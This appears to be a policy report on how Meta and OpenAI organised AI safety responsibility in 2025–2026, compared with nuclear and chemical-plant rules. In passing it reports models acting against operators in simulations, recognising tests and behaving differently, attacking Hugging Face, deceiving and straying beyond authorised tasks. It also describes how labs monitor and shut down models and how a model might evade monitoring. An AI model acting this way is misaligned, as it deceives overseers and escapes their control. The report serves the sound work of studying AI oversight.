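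The report's content is much stronger than its timing. In more than 150 pages, Meta concluded that, before safeguards, Muse Spark probably reached the high-risk level for chemical and biological weapons. Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added monitoring for persistent misuse, and judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower. The 2025 framework would probably have allowed the same release, since it also let Meta reduce a high risk with safeguards.

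Meta also published unflattering results. Attackers who adapted their requests over several turns got Muse Spark to break its content rules in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Muse Spark recognized tests as tests more often than any other model the group had examined. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Meta found an effect on behavior in three of 20 evaluations, and none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. Kahn reported that the company decided the problem was "not a blocking concern for release".

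Apollo's involvement is valuable because Meta had a poor record of testing its own models. It had admitted using special unreleased versions of Llama 4 to get better benchmark scores. Meta printed Apollo's finding in the report's summary, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted only favorable numbers.

The framework also gives examples of the scores a model must reach, which makes it possible to compare the promise with the result.

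| Test | Meta's limit | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER: refuses or safely answers dangerous biology requests | At least 80% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| MASK: stays honest under pressure | At least 40% | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| Agentic Misalignment: acts against its operators' interests in a simulation | At most 50% | 47.7% | 1.1% |

Muse Spark passed the first two tests easily. On the third it came within 2.3 points of the 50% limit, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta published the limit on the day it launched the model, and had very probably run the test by then. There is no evidence that Meta chose the limit to fit the score, and the limit may not have applied to Muse Spark, since it covers only models that reach certain levels of skill. But the Chief AI Officer and the director confirm changes to the framework and also judge models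 against it, so someone outside the lab would be better placed to decide whether 50% was a sensible limit.

### Reports on later models

Meta kept publishing reports, including a separate one, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, for a version of Muse Spark that works on parts of a problem in parallel. Such an upgrade is easy to overlook, and the framework reduces that risk by requiring a new report when added tools or working methods make a model materially more capable in a dangerous area.

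Muse Spark 1.1 came out on 9 July 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*, and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) carries the same date. It solved 92.9% of the Cybench challenges, up from 65.4%, and Meta could no longer rule out that the model, without safeguards, posed a high risk of helping with cyberattacks. Meta was also about to let outside developers build on the model on a large scale for the first time. It followed the sequence its framework prescribes by adding protections for that use, trying the model with a small group of external users and then releasing it.

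The July report gives less detail about the release decision. Meta had promised that its reports would detail the internal process that recommended a model for release, but the governance section is a single paragraph that repeats the risk levels and states that Meta followed the framework. It does not identify who approved the release or describe any disagreement. The omission is small, but clear responsibility for decisions was supposed to be the new framework's main improvement.

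Meta also promised to publish a model spec, a description of how its models should behave, including whether they accept being shut down, and then to test each model against it. The framework set no date. In July Meta tested Muse Spark 1.1 against a set of behavioral principles, including cases in which two principles conflict, and described this as following a "behavior specification" from the Muse Spark report. So Meta was already doing some form of the promised testing. A separate public spec would let outsiders judge whether the principles were right.

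### The Virtue AI hires

In June 2026 Meta hired three founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that sells AI security tools, along with other members of its team. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* quoted an internal memo that called keeping AI systems safe and reliable "foundational" as Meta built more capable agents. Virtue's work included automated red-teaming and guardrails that operate while a model runs, so the founders had skills needed for the new framework.

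Bo Li and Dawn Song reported to Nat Friedman, an executive at the lab, and Sanmi Koyejo reported to Fergus at FAIR. Meta may have wanted them close to the people building agents, which is the usual argument for embedding reviewers. Under this arrangement, the director responsible for risk assessment did not directly manage some of the company's best-known new safety specialists.

The arrangement lasted little more than three months. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reported on 2 October that Meta was letting the Virtue employees go. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, blamed clashing work styles and said that the lab remained focused on safety, alignment and severe risks. Less than four weeks earlier, on 8 September, Meta had launched Muse, a personal AI agent of the kind it had hired these agent-security specialists to protect.

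The reversal does not show that Meta broke a commitment. The framework was in force before the Virtue staff arrived, and the lab's existing safety team continued without them. Meta published its Muse Spark 1.1 report within about two weeks of hiring them, so they could have contributed little to it. The departures do raise a question about resources, because in June Meta evidently thought it needed these people. Stone did not say who would take over their work.

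### How far Meta is a counterexample

By 2026 Meta had a clearer owner for its safety framework than in 2025 and was publishing longer, more regular reports. This followed a year of reorganization, so reorganization does not always weaken ownership. The effect probably depends on whether the change spreads responsibility or concentrates it. When Meta dispersed staff in 2023, it spread responsibility over several groups. When it created Meta Superintelligence Labs, it put the company's AI work under one executive, who was an obvious person to make responsible for its risks.

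But the new structure may not have caused the improvement. New legal duties could have pushed Meta to specify who was responsible for what. Muse Spark also gave it a practical reason to do so, since the model probably reached a risk level at which Meta needed to justify releasing it. And because Meta's earlier framework had identified no responsible official, naming almost anyone would have been an improvement.

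The arrangement has not yet gone through a change of leadership. Wang was still chief AI officer in October 2026, when the lab released Muse Wonder, the first of its models that Meta calls frontier-class. If he leaves, or Zuckerberg divides the lab again, Meta will have to decide who takes over his two roles, and could give them to different people. The framework is due for revision by April 2027, and under its current terms Wang and the director would have to approve any change to their own powers.

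## OpenAI's Preparedness and Mission Alignment teams, 2024–2026

OpenAI's Preparedness team tested models the company was about to release to see whether they could help someone cause a catastrophe, while its Superalignment team studied systems that did not exist yet. OpenAI gave Preparedness specific duties in a published safety framework, so outsiders can trace those duties as the arrangements for carrying them out changed. The team had three heads in less than three years and went about eleven months without one. In August 2026, OpenAI and the Financial Times disagreed about whether the team still existed.

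### The duties OpenAI gave to Preparedness

In an October update for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) described plans for a framework on severe risks. The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), was published on 18 December and covered four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models that act on their own. The company would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in each category, both with and without safeguards. It promised to release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and to develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

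Both promises depend on someone doing the rating, and OpenAI gave that job to Preparedness by name. The team had to design and run the tests, keep a scorecard of the results, look for dangers outside the four categories and forecast when a model might reach the next level. It also had to send a monthly report to the company's leaders, the board and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews test results and recommends whether safeguards are sufficient.

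In a hypothetical case that OpenAI worked through, the Preparedness team finds a better prompting method and calculates that a model now in training will reach the critical level for cyberattacks within six months. The team asks the Safety Advisory Group for an urgent review, and the group and the chief executive accept the forecast. Because of the forecast, OpenAI knows that it has to stop training the model, and it does so until safeguards bring the rating down.

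Preparedness had written duties and a regular channel to the board, but it could not block a release itself. The advisory group made a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate made the decision, and the board could reverse it. OpenAI added that its leaders could decide without the advisory group, so the group could not "filibuster".

### Three heads and an eleven-month gap

The table draws on the AI industry newsletter Obsolete, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

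| Period | Head of Preparedness | What happened next | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning | 9 |
| July 2024 to March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | He joined a healthcare team at OpenAI as an intern | 8 |
| March 2025 to February 2026 | None; several teams shared the work | OpenAI hired a new head from Anthropic | 11 |
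| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | He moved to work on AI that improves itself | 5 |

The three heads served a total of 22 months, an average of about 7.3 months each. The team had no head for 11 months, a third of the 33 months from October 2023 to July 2026. These figures are counted from month to month, so each could be off by a few weeks. The starting date is also debatable, since Obsolete dates the team to December 2023, when the framework appeared. That date would shorten Mądry's tenure to seven months and the average to 6.7. Quiñonero Candela's end date comes from his post of 14 April 2025, in which he wrote that he had changed jobs three weeks earlier.

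The head of Preparedness post became vacant a second time when Scandinaro moved. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI described who was leading the work but did not mention a head of Preparedness. If it had still appointed nobody by early December, the post had been empty for another four months.

OpenAI did not publicly announce Mądry's move. An anonymous former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If this one person's opinion is right, the team lost most of its influence in July 2024 but kept all its written duties.

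Quiñonero Candela seems to have left by choice. He wrote that he had drifted away from hands-on technical work and wanted to return to it. Tejal Patwardhan had been managing the team's daily operations, so the testing could have continued after he left. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, some focusing on capabilities and others on evaluations or safeguards. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group.

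By December 2025 OpenAI wanted a single head again. It advertised a base salary of $550,000 plus shares for someone to run the framework, develop threat models, set risk thresholds and decide when a model needed more safeguards or a restricted release. The advertisement suggests that OpenAI had found the shared arrangement inadequate, although the company may also have been expecting more dangerous models.

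### The people above the team

Preparedness was part of a larger organization, Safety Systems, whose leadership was steadier. Lilian Weng ran Safety Systems until November 2024, and Johannes Heidecke then ran it until July 2026. Heidecke's work included the preparedness tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. So the team had a senior manager above it throughout the first gap.

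OpenAI also had a Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, became its chair around February 2025. A spokesperson described her as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including judgments about which safeguards a model needed. OpenAI's leaders appoint the chair and members, who serve for one year and may serve again. The rotation was meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, but a chair who depends on the executives for reappointment may hesitate to oppose them. OpenAI also did not publish the members' names in its framework.

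The board's Safety and Security Committee is more independent of OpenAI's executives than the Preparedness and Mission Alignment teams were. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its members included Altman and five senior employees. Altman left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. By April 2025 only two of the five employees, Matt Knight and Jakub Pachocki, still had the same or similar jobs at OpenAI.

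OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversees major model releases. The committee is now part of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021. The committee can review decisions and demand information from executives, and the board can reverse the executives' decisions.

The committee's oversight depends on the information it receives. In 2023, OpenAI promised to send the board the relevant documents without being asked, and the Preparedness team was to add a monthly report. In the 2025 version of the framework, the company promised the committee "visibility into processes" and the right to require reports, but a director who has to request a report would first need to suspect a problem.

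### The framework loses its named team

OpenAI published the new version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, three weeks after Quiñonero Candela changed jobs and shortly after Obsolete asked the company about him. He had helped prepare the new version. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the changes as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for safeguards. The full text, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), also changed who was responsible for what.

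| Task | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test models and compile the results | Preparedness, in a scorecard | No team named; a "Capabilities Report" goes to the Safety Advisory Group |
| Report regularly on risks | Preparedness, every month | No monthly report listed; reports accompany each release in scope |
| Oversee the framework | Company leaders, under the board | Safety Advisory Group, with the "safety organization leader" |
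| Rehearse emergencies | Advisory group to call a drill about once a year, Preparedness to manage it | Deprioritized in favor of continuous red-teaming |
| Decide on a release | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse | The same |

OpenAI removed Preparedness from the list, which made the framework match the company's new organization. From April 2025, the company could therefore split up the team without violating the framework. The removal is easy to miss because the word "Preparedness" is still in the title.

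Some of the changes were improvements. OpenAI was releasing models more often, so it planned to run automated tests on every release and add slower expert studies where the results were unclear. A report tied to a particular launch may also be more useful than a monthly summary to the person deciding on that launch. The company also stopped judging safeguards by rerunning the danger tests on the protected model, a method it now called flawed, and said it would assess each safeguard separately.

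Other changes to the framework weakened OpenAI's commitments. OpenAI removed persuasion, arguing that it did not fit the new criteria for severe harm, and said it would address the problem through usage policies and by investigating misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called that argument "entirely unpersuasive". OpenAI also allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remain more protective than the rival.

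Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". His example was the testing of fine-tuned models, which are trained further for a particular purpose. In 2023 OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for specific kinds of misuse, since an attacker might fine-tune them in the same way. In 2025 it mentioned such tests as an example for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) it planned to release. In the change log, OpenAI listed the removal of persuasion and the lower priority for drills, but described its new approach to testing only as more detailed. It therefore explained those two reductions publicly, as the Seoul text requires, but not the reduction in testing.

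Such promises were hard to track inside the company too. One former employee wrote to Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed". The employee could never work out what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise or "who was working on it". The employee left before the revision, while OpenAI still had a written list of the team's duties. One employee's experience may not be typical, and someone in another department would have had less need to know. But the remark shows that staff may not know who is responsible for a promise even when a public document names the owner.

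### GPT-4.1 and an earlier late report

On 14 April 2025, the day before it published the new framework, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. The company told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a report.

The White House commitment covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time of signing, so whether OpenAI fell short by omitting the report depends on how one ranks GPT-4.1. OpenAI advertised it as better at coding and following instructions than GPT-4o, its flagship model for text, images and sound, but did not present it as its most capable system. The omission looks more like a narrow interpretation of the promise than a clear breach. However, readers could not check that interpretation against test results, because those would have been in the missing report.

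Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, is a clearer case. OpenAI released it in February 2025 and published its safety report weeks later. In that report, OpenAI called the product a frontier model. The White House text set no deadline, so the delay was a mild shortfall, similar to Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The earlier lapse in reporting happened while Quiñonero Candela was still head of Preparedness, so the lack of a head cannot explain it. Because OpenAI's reporting was already slipping, the lack of a head is also a weaker explanation for GPT-4.1. The pace of releases fits both cases better. That April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI replied that its practices were still rigorous and that such descriptions were not "very fair".

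### What Mission Alignment did

The Mission Alignment team's job was to explain and promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Many people have mistaken it for a technical alignment research team because of its name.

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, the same day that Murati, the chief technology officer, announced she was leaving. Platformer reported that the team had seven employees when OpenAI dissolved it in early 2026, after about 16 months. The company moved them to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". Achiam told colleagues in July that he was leaving.

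Several outlets took the Mission Alignment team for a technical safety team. The Next Web called it Superalignment's successor, and Gizmodo wrote that it "seems to have been" the successor. OpenAI contributed to the confusion. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quoted the company's description of work to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values".

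Mission Alignment was much smaller than Superalignment and more closely connected to AGI Readiness. Brundage had helped transfer some of AGI Readiness's projects to it, and any still running in February 2026 had to move again. But OpenAI had not assigned Mission Alignment to test models or publish reports, so its closure has little bearing on whether the company kept its safety commitments.

### Safety moves under research

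In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, and expanded her title to vice president of research and safety. Heidecke told staff the same week that he was leaving. Zeff reported in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (2026) that Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, would run Safety Systems as interim head and report to Glaese.

Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the merger in a memo. He wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

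That week's new model, GPT-5.6, supports his argument. OpenAI acknowledged that the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behavior compared with earlier ones. Such faults can arise during training, and a reviewer who first sees the model just before launch has little time to correct them.

Critics argued, according to The Next Web, that a safety team inside research is less independent than one that reports separately, and so has less leverage to delay or block a product. Glaese was now responsible for both research progress and the checks that might slow it. Her position resembled Alexandr Wang's at Meta, although she came from alignment research and had not been running the company's whole AI effort. The critics' objection would apply to anyone in the job, because a manager with two goals has to trade one against the other, and this arrangement let her do so before anyone outside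 her organization heard of the disagreement.

OpenAI also lost experienced people at several levels around the time of the merger. Besides Heidecke, Agarwal left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, and Scandinaro gave up the Preparedness post at the end of the month. Heidecke and Agarwal had been the two people best placed to cover for a missing head of Preparedness in 2025, but both were gone when the post became vacant again.

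Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. Many executives with no role in safety also left that summer. One source told Axios that the wider turnover was an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders, though the source may not have meant the safety staff.

### The August dispute

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. The table gives both accounts, as reported by The Next Web and Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026).

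| Question | Financial Times | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team still exist? | No, OpenAI disbanded it | Yes |
| Who leads the work? | Senior staff in existing teams, divided by subject | Research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement |
| Whom do they report to? | Not named | Saachi Jain, "our head of safety" |
| Why did it change? | "Streamlining" before a stock market listing | No reason in its statement |

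Neither side disputes that OpenAI divided the work by subject, that the subject leads report to Jain, or that Scandinaro moved. Engadget understood Scandinaro's move to be the only change to the team. It is unclear whether the people under the different leads still form one team or have joined others. OpenAI's statement would be true if they shared a budget and met every week, but it might also be true if they had little in common except reporting to Jain.

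The corrections don't settle whether the original reports were accurate. Engadget changed its headline and apologized, but its new account seems to rest on what OpenAI told it. The Next Web added OpenAI's denial, admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing, and left its original article unchanged underneath. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by 18 August.

The Financial Times reports that the team was dispersed, whereas by OpenAI's account it still exists but its leader has left without a successor. Dispersal would do more damage to the group's shared knowledge, but in either case nobody below Jain is responsible for looking at all the severe risks together, and Jain also runs the rest of Safety Systems.

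OpenAI gave a good reason for having such a person in its 2025 framework. A model that can hack well and work unsupervised for long periods might evade the company's monitoring, and OpenAI would then lose its ability to track every other risk. A biology lead who relies on that monitoring therefore needs to know what the cybersecurity lead has found. Jain can arrange for them to share their findings, but before July doing so was part of Scandinaro's job.

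There is also a reasonable case for the new structure. Besides the usual argument for placing reviewers with engineers, The Next Web pointed out that warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and not acted on. But OpenAI had tried something similar in 2025 and returned to a single head within a year.

Neither version amounts to a broken promise. OpenAI (2026) had said in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but the company had removed the team's duties from that document more than a year earlier.

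### Holding back the Astra models

OpenAI then slowed its model development, which suggests that the July changes had not left its safety staff without influence. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the critical level for cyberattacks. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and that its new monitoring would require about 20% extra computing power.

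The 2025 framework committed OpenAI to halting development of any model that reached the critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to do so, and set out the safeguards that such a model required. This was broadly what OpenAI had promised, but outsiders cannot tell whether all work on Astra stopped in the meantime, because the announced pause covered one large training run.

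OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became critical, though it did not promise to. It was still working on the new version in mid-August, and its September announcement linked to the April 2025 version. This suggests that Astra's abilities grew faster than the company had planned for.

OpenAI then went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on September 28, citing the Wall Street Journal. Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Journal described more deception and more difficulty staying within authorized tasks. Canceling a flagship release is a large sacrifice for a company preparing for a stock market listing, so this is substantial evidence that safety tests could still change a launch after the merger.

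It is less clear who influenced the August decision. The Next Web noted that OpenAI did not say who made it, and Jain's public explanation in September does not establish that she could have stopped the release on her own. The Hugging Face incident had also brought letters from members of Congress and attention from a British regulator, and that scrutiny might have led executives to hold the models back however the company was organized.

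On the day of the Reuters report, OpenAI published guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that bear directly on the independence objection. They argued that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that several senior people should review the documents, each with the power to veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) listed the reviewers as a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Managers of a run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews, and training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

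Under such a rule, Jain could stop a training run even though she reports to the head of research. The Safety Advisory Group has never had that power. The proposal would therefore undo much of the damage critics saw in the merger, at least for training, though the veto would not automatically extend to releases. OpenAI called these early guidelines and said it was still developing a framework to formalize them, although IT之家 reported that the company had begun applying them.

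### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced days later that he had quit. OpenAI keeps its White House promise on public reporting through these reports, so he was one of the few identifiable people at the company responsible for part of a specific commitment. He had worked there for three and a half years and counted himself among its longest-serving employees.

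In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, Robinson wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thought OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care, and he wanted the kind of rigor used at nuclear plants. He mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a model, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", whose scale grows as the systems become more capable.

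OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety measures. It could cite the delayed release as a recent example, which Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reported alongside the worker's criticism. One such decision doesn't refute a complaint about how the company usually works, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI always puts launches ahead of safety.

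In the passages that news outlets quoted, Robinson blamed the company's pace and habits and did not mention the reorganizations. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the culture was broken, which a new reporting line would not fix. Chen had also noted that OpenAI was training and releasing models faster than before, but he concluded that safety staff should move closer to the researchers. Robinson thought the company was moving too fast to be careful. If he is right, the merger may have helped OpenAI coordinate its safety work without giving anyone more time to do it.

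On 18 November, OpenAI gave a fuller account of its controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, internal use and public release. It said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that OpenAI trains models in an environment without internet access and stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has gone online. For research jobs, staff can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

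A reorganization is less likely to weaken controls like these than the duties OpenAI gave to Preparedness in 2023, because a shutdown system works the same way whoever runs the team. The 35-second limit is also precise enough for an auditor to test, unlike a duty to look for unknown risks. But a person still has to give the shutdown order, and someone has to judge whether the deception found in a test is bad enough to cancel a launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

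## Rules that require someone to hold the safety duty

OpenAI was free to remove the Preparedness team's duties from its framework in 2025 because it had set those duties itself. Operators of nuclear sites in Britain, by contrast, must assess a reorganization before they carry it out, and a regulator can order them to stop. Several AI rules now require companies to define or describe who is responsible for safety, but a company can usually reorganize before it explains the change, and it may not have to explain it at all.

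### Texas City and Castleford

On 23 March 2005 an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) traced part of the cause to decisions that BP's leaders had made years earlier. In testimony published by the CSB (2007), its chair told Congress that BP's chief executive had ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending across the group shortly after BP acquired the refinery in its merger with Amoco. She also described a "checkbook mentality" that BP's own safety audit had identified at the refinery in 2003, in which managers spent the money they had and did not ask for more to deal with known risks.

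The investigators looked at the reorganization as well as the cuts and found that BP had "only informally assessed" how the changes after the merger would affect safety, according to Human Factors 101's *Organisational change*, a guide to human error in hazardous industries. The CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) recommended that the US workplace safety regulator require companies to review mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts that might affect the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases.

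The reorganization was one of several causes. The refinery used a drum that vented flammable liquid and vapor straight into the air, and BP had parked trailers as close as 121 feet from it. All 15 victims died in or near those trailers, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*. A careful review of the merger would not have led BP to move the trailers, but it might have shown BP which people and budgets the refinery could not safely lose.

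An earlier British accident was more directly connected to a reorganization. In 1992 a fire killed five employees of Hickson & Welch, a chemical company in Castleford, while workers were cleaning a vessel that held potentially unstable sludge. The company had recently reorganized. Inexperienced team leaders, who reported to an overworked area manager, had arranged the cleaning.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, used the case in a 2003 information sheet for employers. The sheet, *Organisational change and major accident hazards* (CHIS7), observes that companies often check changes to their organization less thoroughly than changes to their equipment. It says this is because people understand the effects of organizational change less well and because industry has no generally accepted method for making such changes safe.

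CHIS7 therefore sets out a three-step method. First, the company makes a senior manager accountable for the safety of the change and writes down the procedure. Second, it assesses the risks of both the new structure and the move to it. Third, it carries out the change in stages, watches for problems and is prepared to reverse its decision.

The second step involves the most work, mainly in an exercise the HSE calls mapping. The company lists everyone the change will affect and all their tasks, including paperwork and emergency roles outside their daily jobs. It then compares the old organization with the new one to find tasks nobody has taken over and people who now have too much to do. It also tests the new arrangement against realistic emergencies. The HSE warns employers about informal knowledge and working relationships that no document records, and about harm that may appear only six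 months to a year later.

Mapping would suit several of the AI cases. When Meta dispersed its Responsible AI staff in 2023, a map would have listed each tool, such as Fairness Flow, and its new owner. Meta may have made such a list privately, but neither CHIS7 nor any AI rule of the time required it to.

*Managing Change in the Nuclear Industry* (2003), also called INSAG-18, applies similar reasoning to nuclear plants worldwide. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, wrote the report for boards, senior executives and regulators. Nuclear companies already had well-established principles for making engineering changes safely, and the group argued that they needed a similar approach to changes in their management and structure.

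Both documents are guidance. An employer that ignores CHIS7 may still break Britain's general safety laws, but it has not broken a specific rule about reorganizations, which the nuclear industry does have.

### How Licence Condition 36 works

A company needs a license to operate a nuclear site in Britain. Condition 36 of the license requires the operator to have enough money and staff to run the site safely, and to control "any change to its organisational structure or resources which may affect safety". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces the condition. Its guide for inspectors, *Organisational change* (2024), describes the procedure ONR expects operators to follow.

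1. The operator keeps a "nuclear baseline", a record of every post that could directly or indirectly affect nuclear safety, with the staff and skills the site needs.
2. When a manager proposes a change, the operator estimates how much harm could follow if it planned the change badly or carried it out badly. It must leave out of this estimate any precautions it intends to take.
3. The operator puts the change in one of four categories according to that estimate, and an independent person checks the choice.
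4. For a serious change, the operator writes a justification. This contains the reasons, an assessment of the risks during and after the change, and a plan that gives each precaution to a particular person.
5. The operator notifies ONR, or waits for its agreement, depending on the category.
6. A qualified person confirms that preparations such as training are complete, and only then allows the change to begin.
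7. The operator monitors early signs of trouble, such as rising overtime or a maintenance backlog, and reviews the result afterwards.

Without the second step, a company that expects its precautions to work could easily classify almost any change as minor, and so avoid the checks that would show whether those precautions were good enough.

Operators may define the categories somewhat differently, but ONR gives these examples.

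| Category | Possible effect on nuclear safety | Examples | Before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major reduction | Merger of operators; outsourcing a safety function on a large scale | ONR must agree |
| 2 | Significant reduction | A large cut to a team with a safety role; transfer of key safety responsibilities | Operator writes to ONR at least 20 working days ahead, and ONR may insist on agreeing |
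| 3 | Minor reduction | A small cut to a team; moving responsibilities between departments | Operator records it in a register that ONR can inspect |
| 4 | Little or none | Staff leaving when a project ends | Same as Category 3 |

Judging by these examples, Microsoft's October 2022 cut to its Ethics and Society team would have been in Category 2 if the team's work had affected nuclear safety.

ONR also looks for "salami slicing", in which a company divides a major change into smaller ones that each fall into a lower category, so operators have to review the combined effect of successive changes. An operator that moved its reviewers as often as Google did between 2022 and 2026 would have had to assess the moves together as well as separately.

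The condition also covers changes at the top of the company. ONR's examples of risky changes include downgrading the head of safety so that they no longer sit on the board or executive team. The board or team would lose a source of independent, authoritative safety advice. Critics of OpenAI's July 2026 merger of safety and research had a similar worry.

Much of this procedure is less legally binding than it looks. ONR's right to agree to Category 1 changes usually comes from the operator's own written arrangements, and according to the guide, such powers have no formal legal basis. ONR's firm legal powers come from the license condition itself. Under the current text, set out in ONR's *LC 36*, a shorter guide to inspections, ONR can require an operator to submit its arrangements for approval, and can order it to halt a change and not restart without consent. ONR expects to order halts rarely.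 Breaking a license condition is a criminal offense, according to the HSE information sheet, so operators have a strong reason to settle disagreements earlier.

### What the AI rules require

In Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for managing risk. Four later sets of rules or promises contain similar provisions, and three of the four are connected with legislation.

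The European Union's Code of Practice came first, in July 2025. It is a voluntary way for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that do not sign must show this by other means. Meta declined to sign that month.

Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* deals with responsibility for severe risks. Signatories must define four jobs:

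- overseeing how the company manages these risks, which normally falls to a committee of the board
- managing the risks, which falls to the executives who run research or products
- supporting and monitoring that work, which falls to a different executive
- assuring the board that the system is adequate, which falls to someone such as the head of internal audit

This scheme is close to the "three lines of defense" model, with the board added. A signatory that follows the detailed version can presume it has met the requirement. In that version, the executive in charge of monitoring must not also be responsible for research or product development. A smaller company can use a simpler arrangement.

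Signatories must also give these people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. A company's senior management and board must oversee the allocation. But the Code does not set an amount, so a team like OpenAI's Superalignment team could still disagree with executives about what was appropriate.

A signatory's safety framework must describe how the company divides these responsibilities. If the company updates the framework, it must record what it changed and why. It must also give an unredacted copy to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, within five business days of approving the update. The company must reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company is not following it. The company has to publish only a summary of the framework, and only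 if publication is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks.

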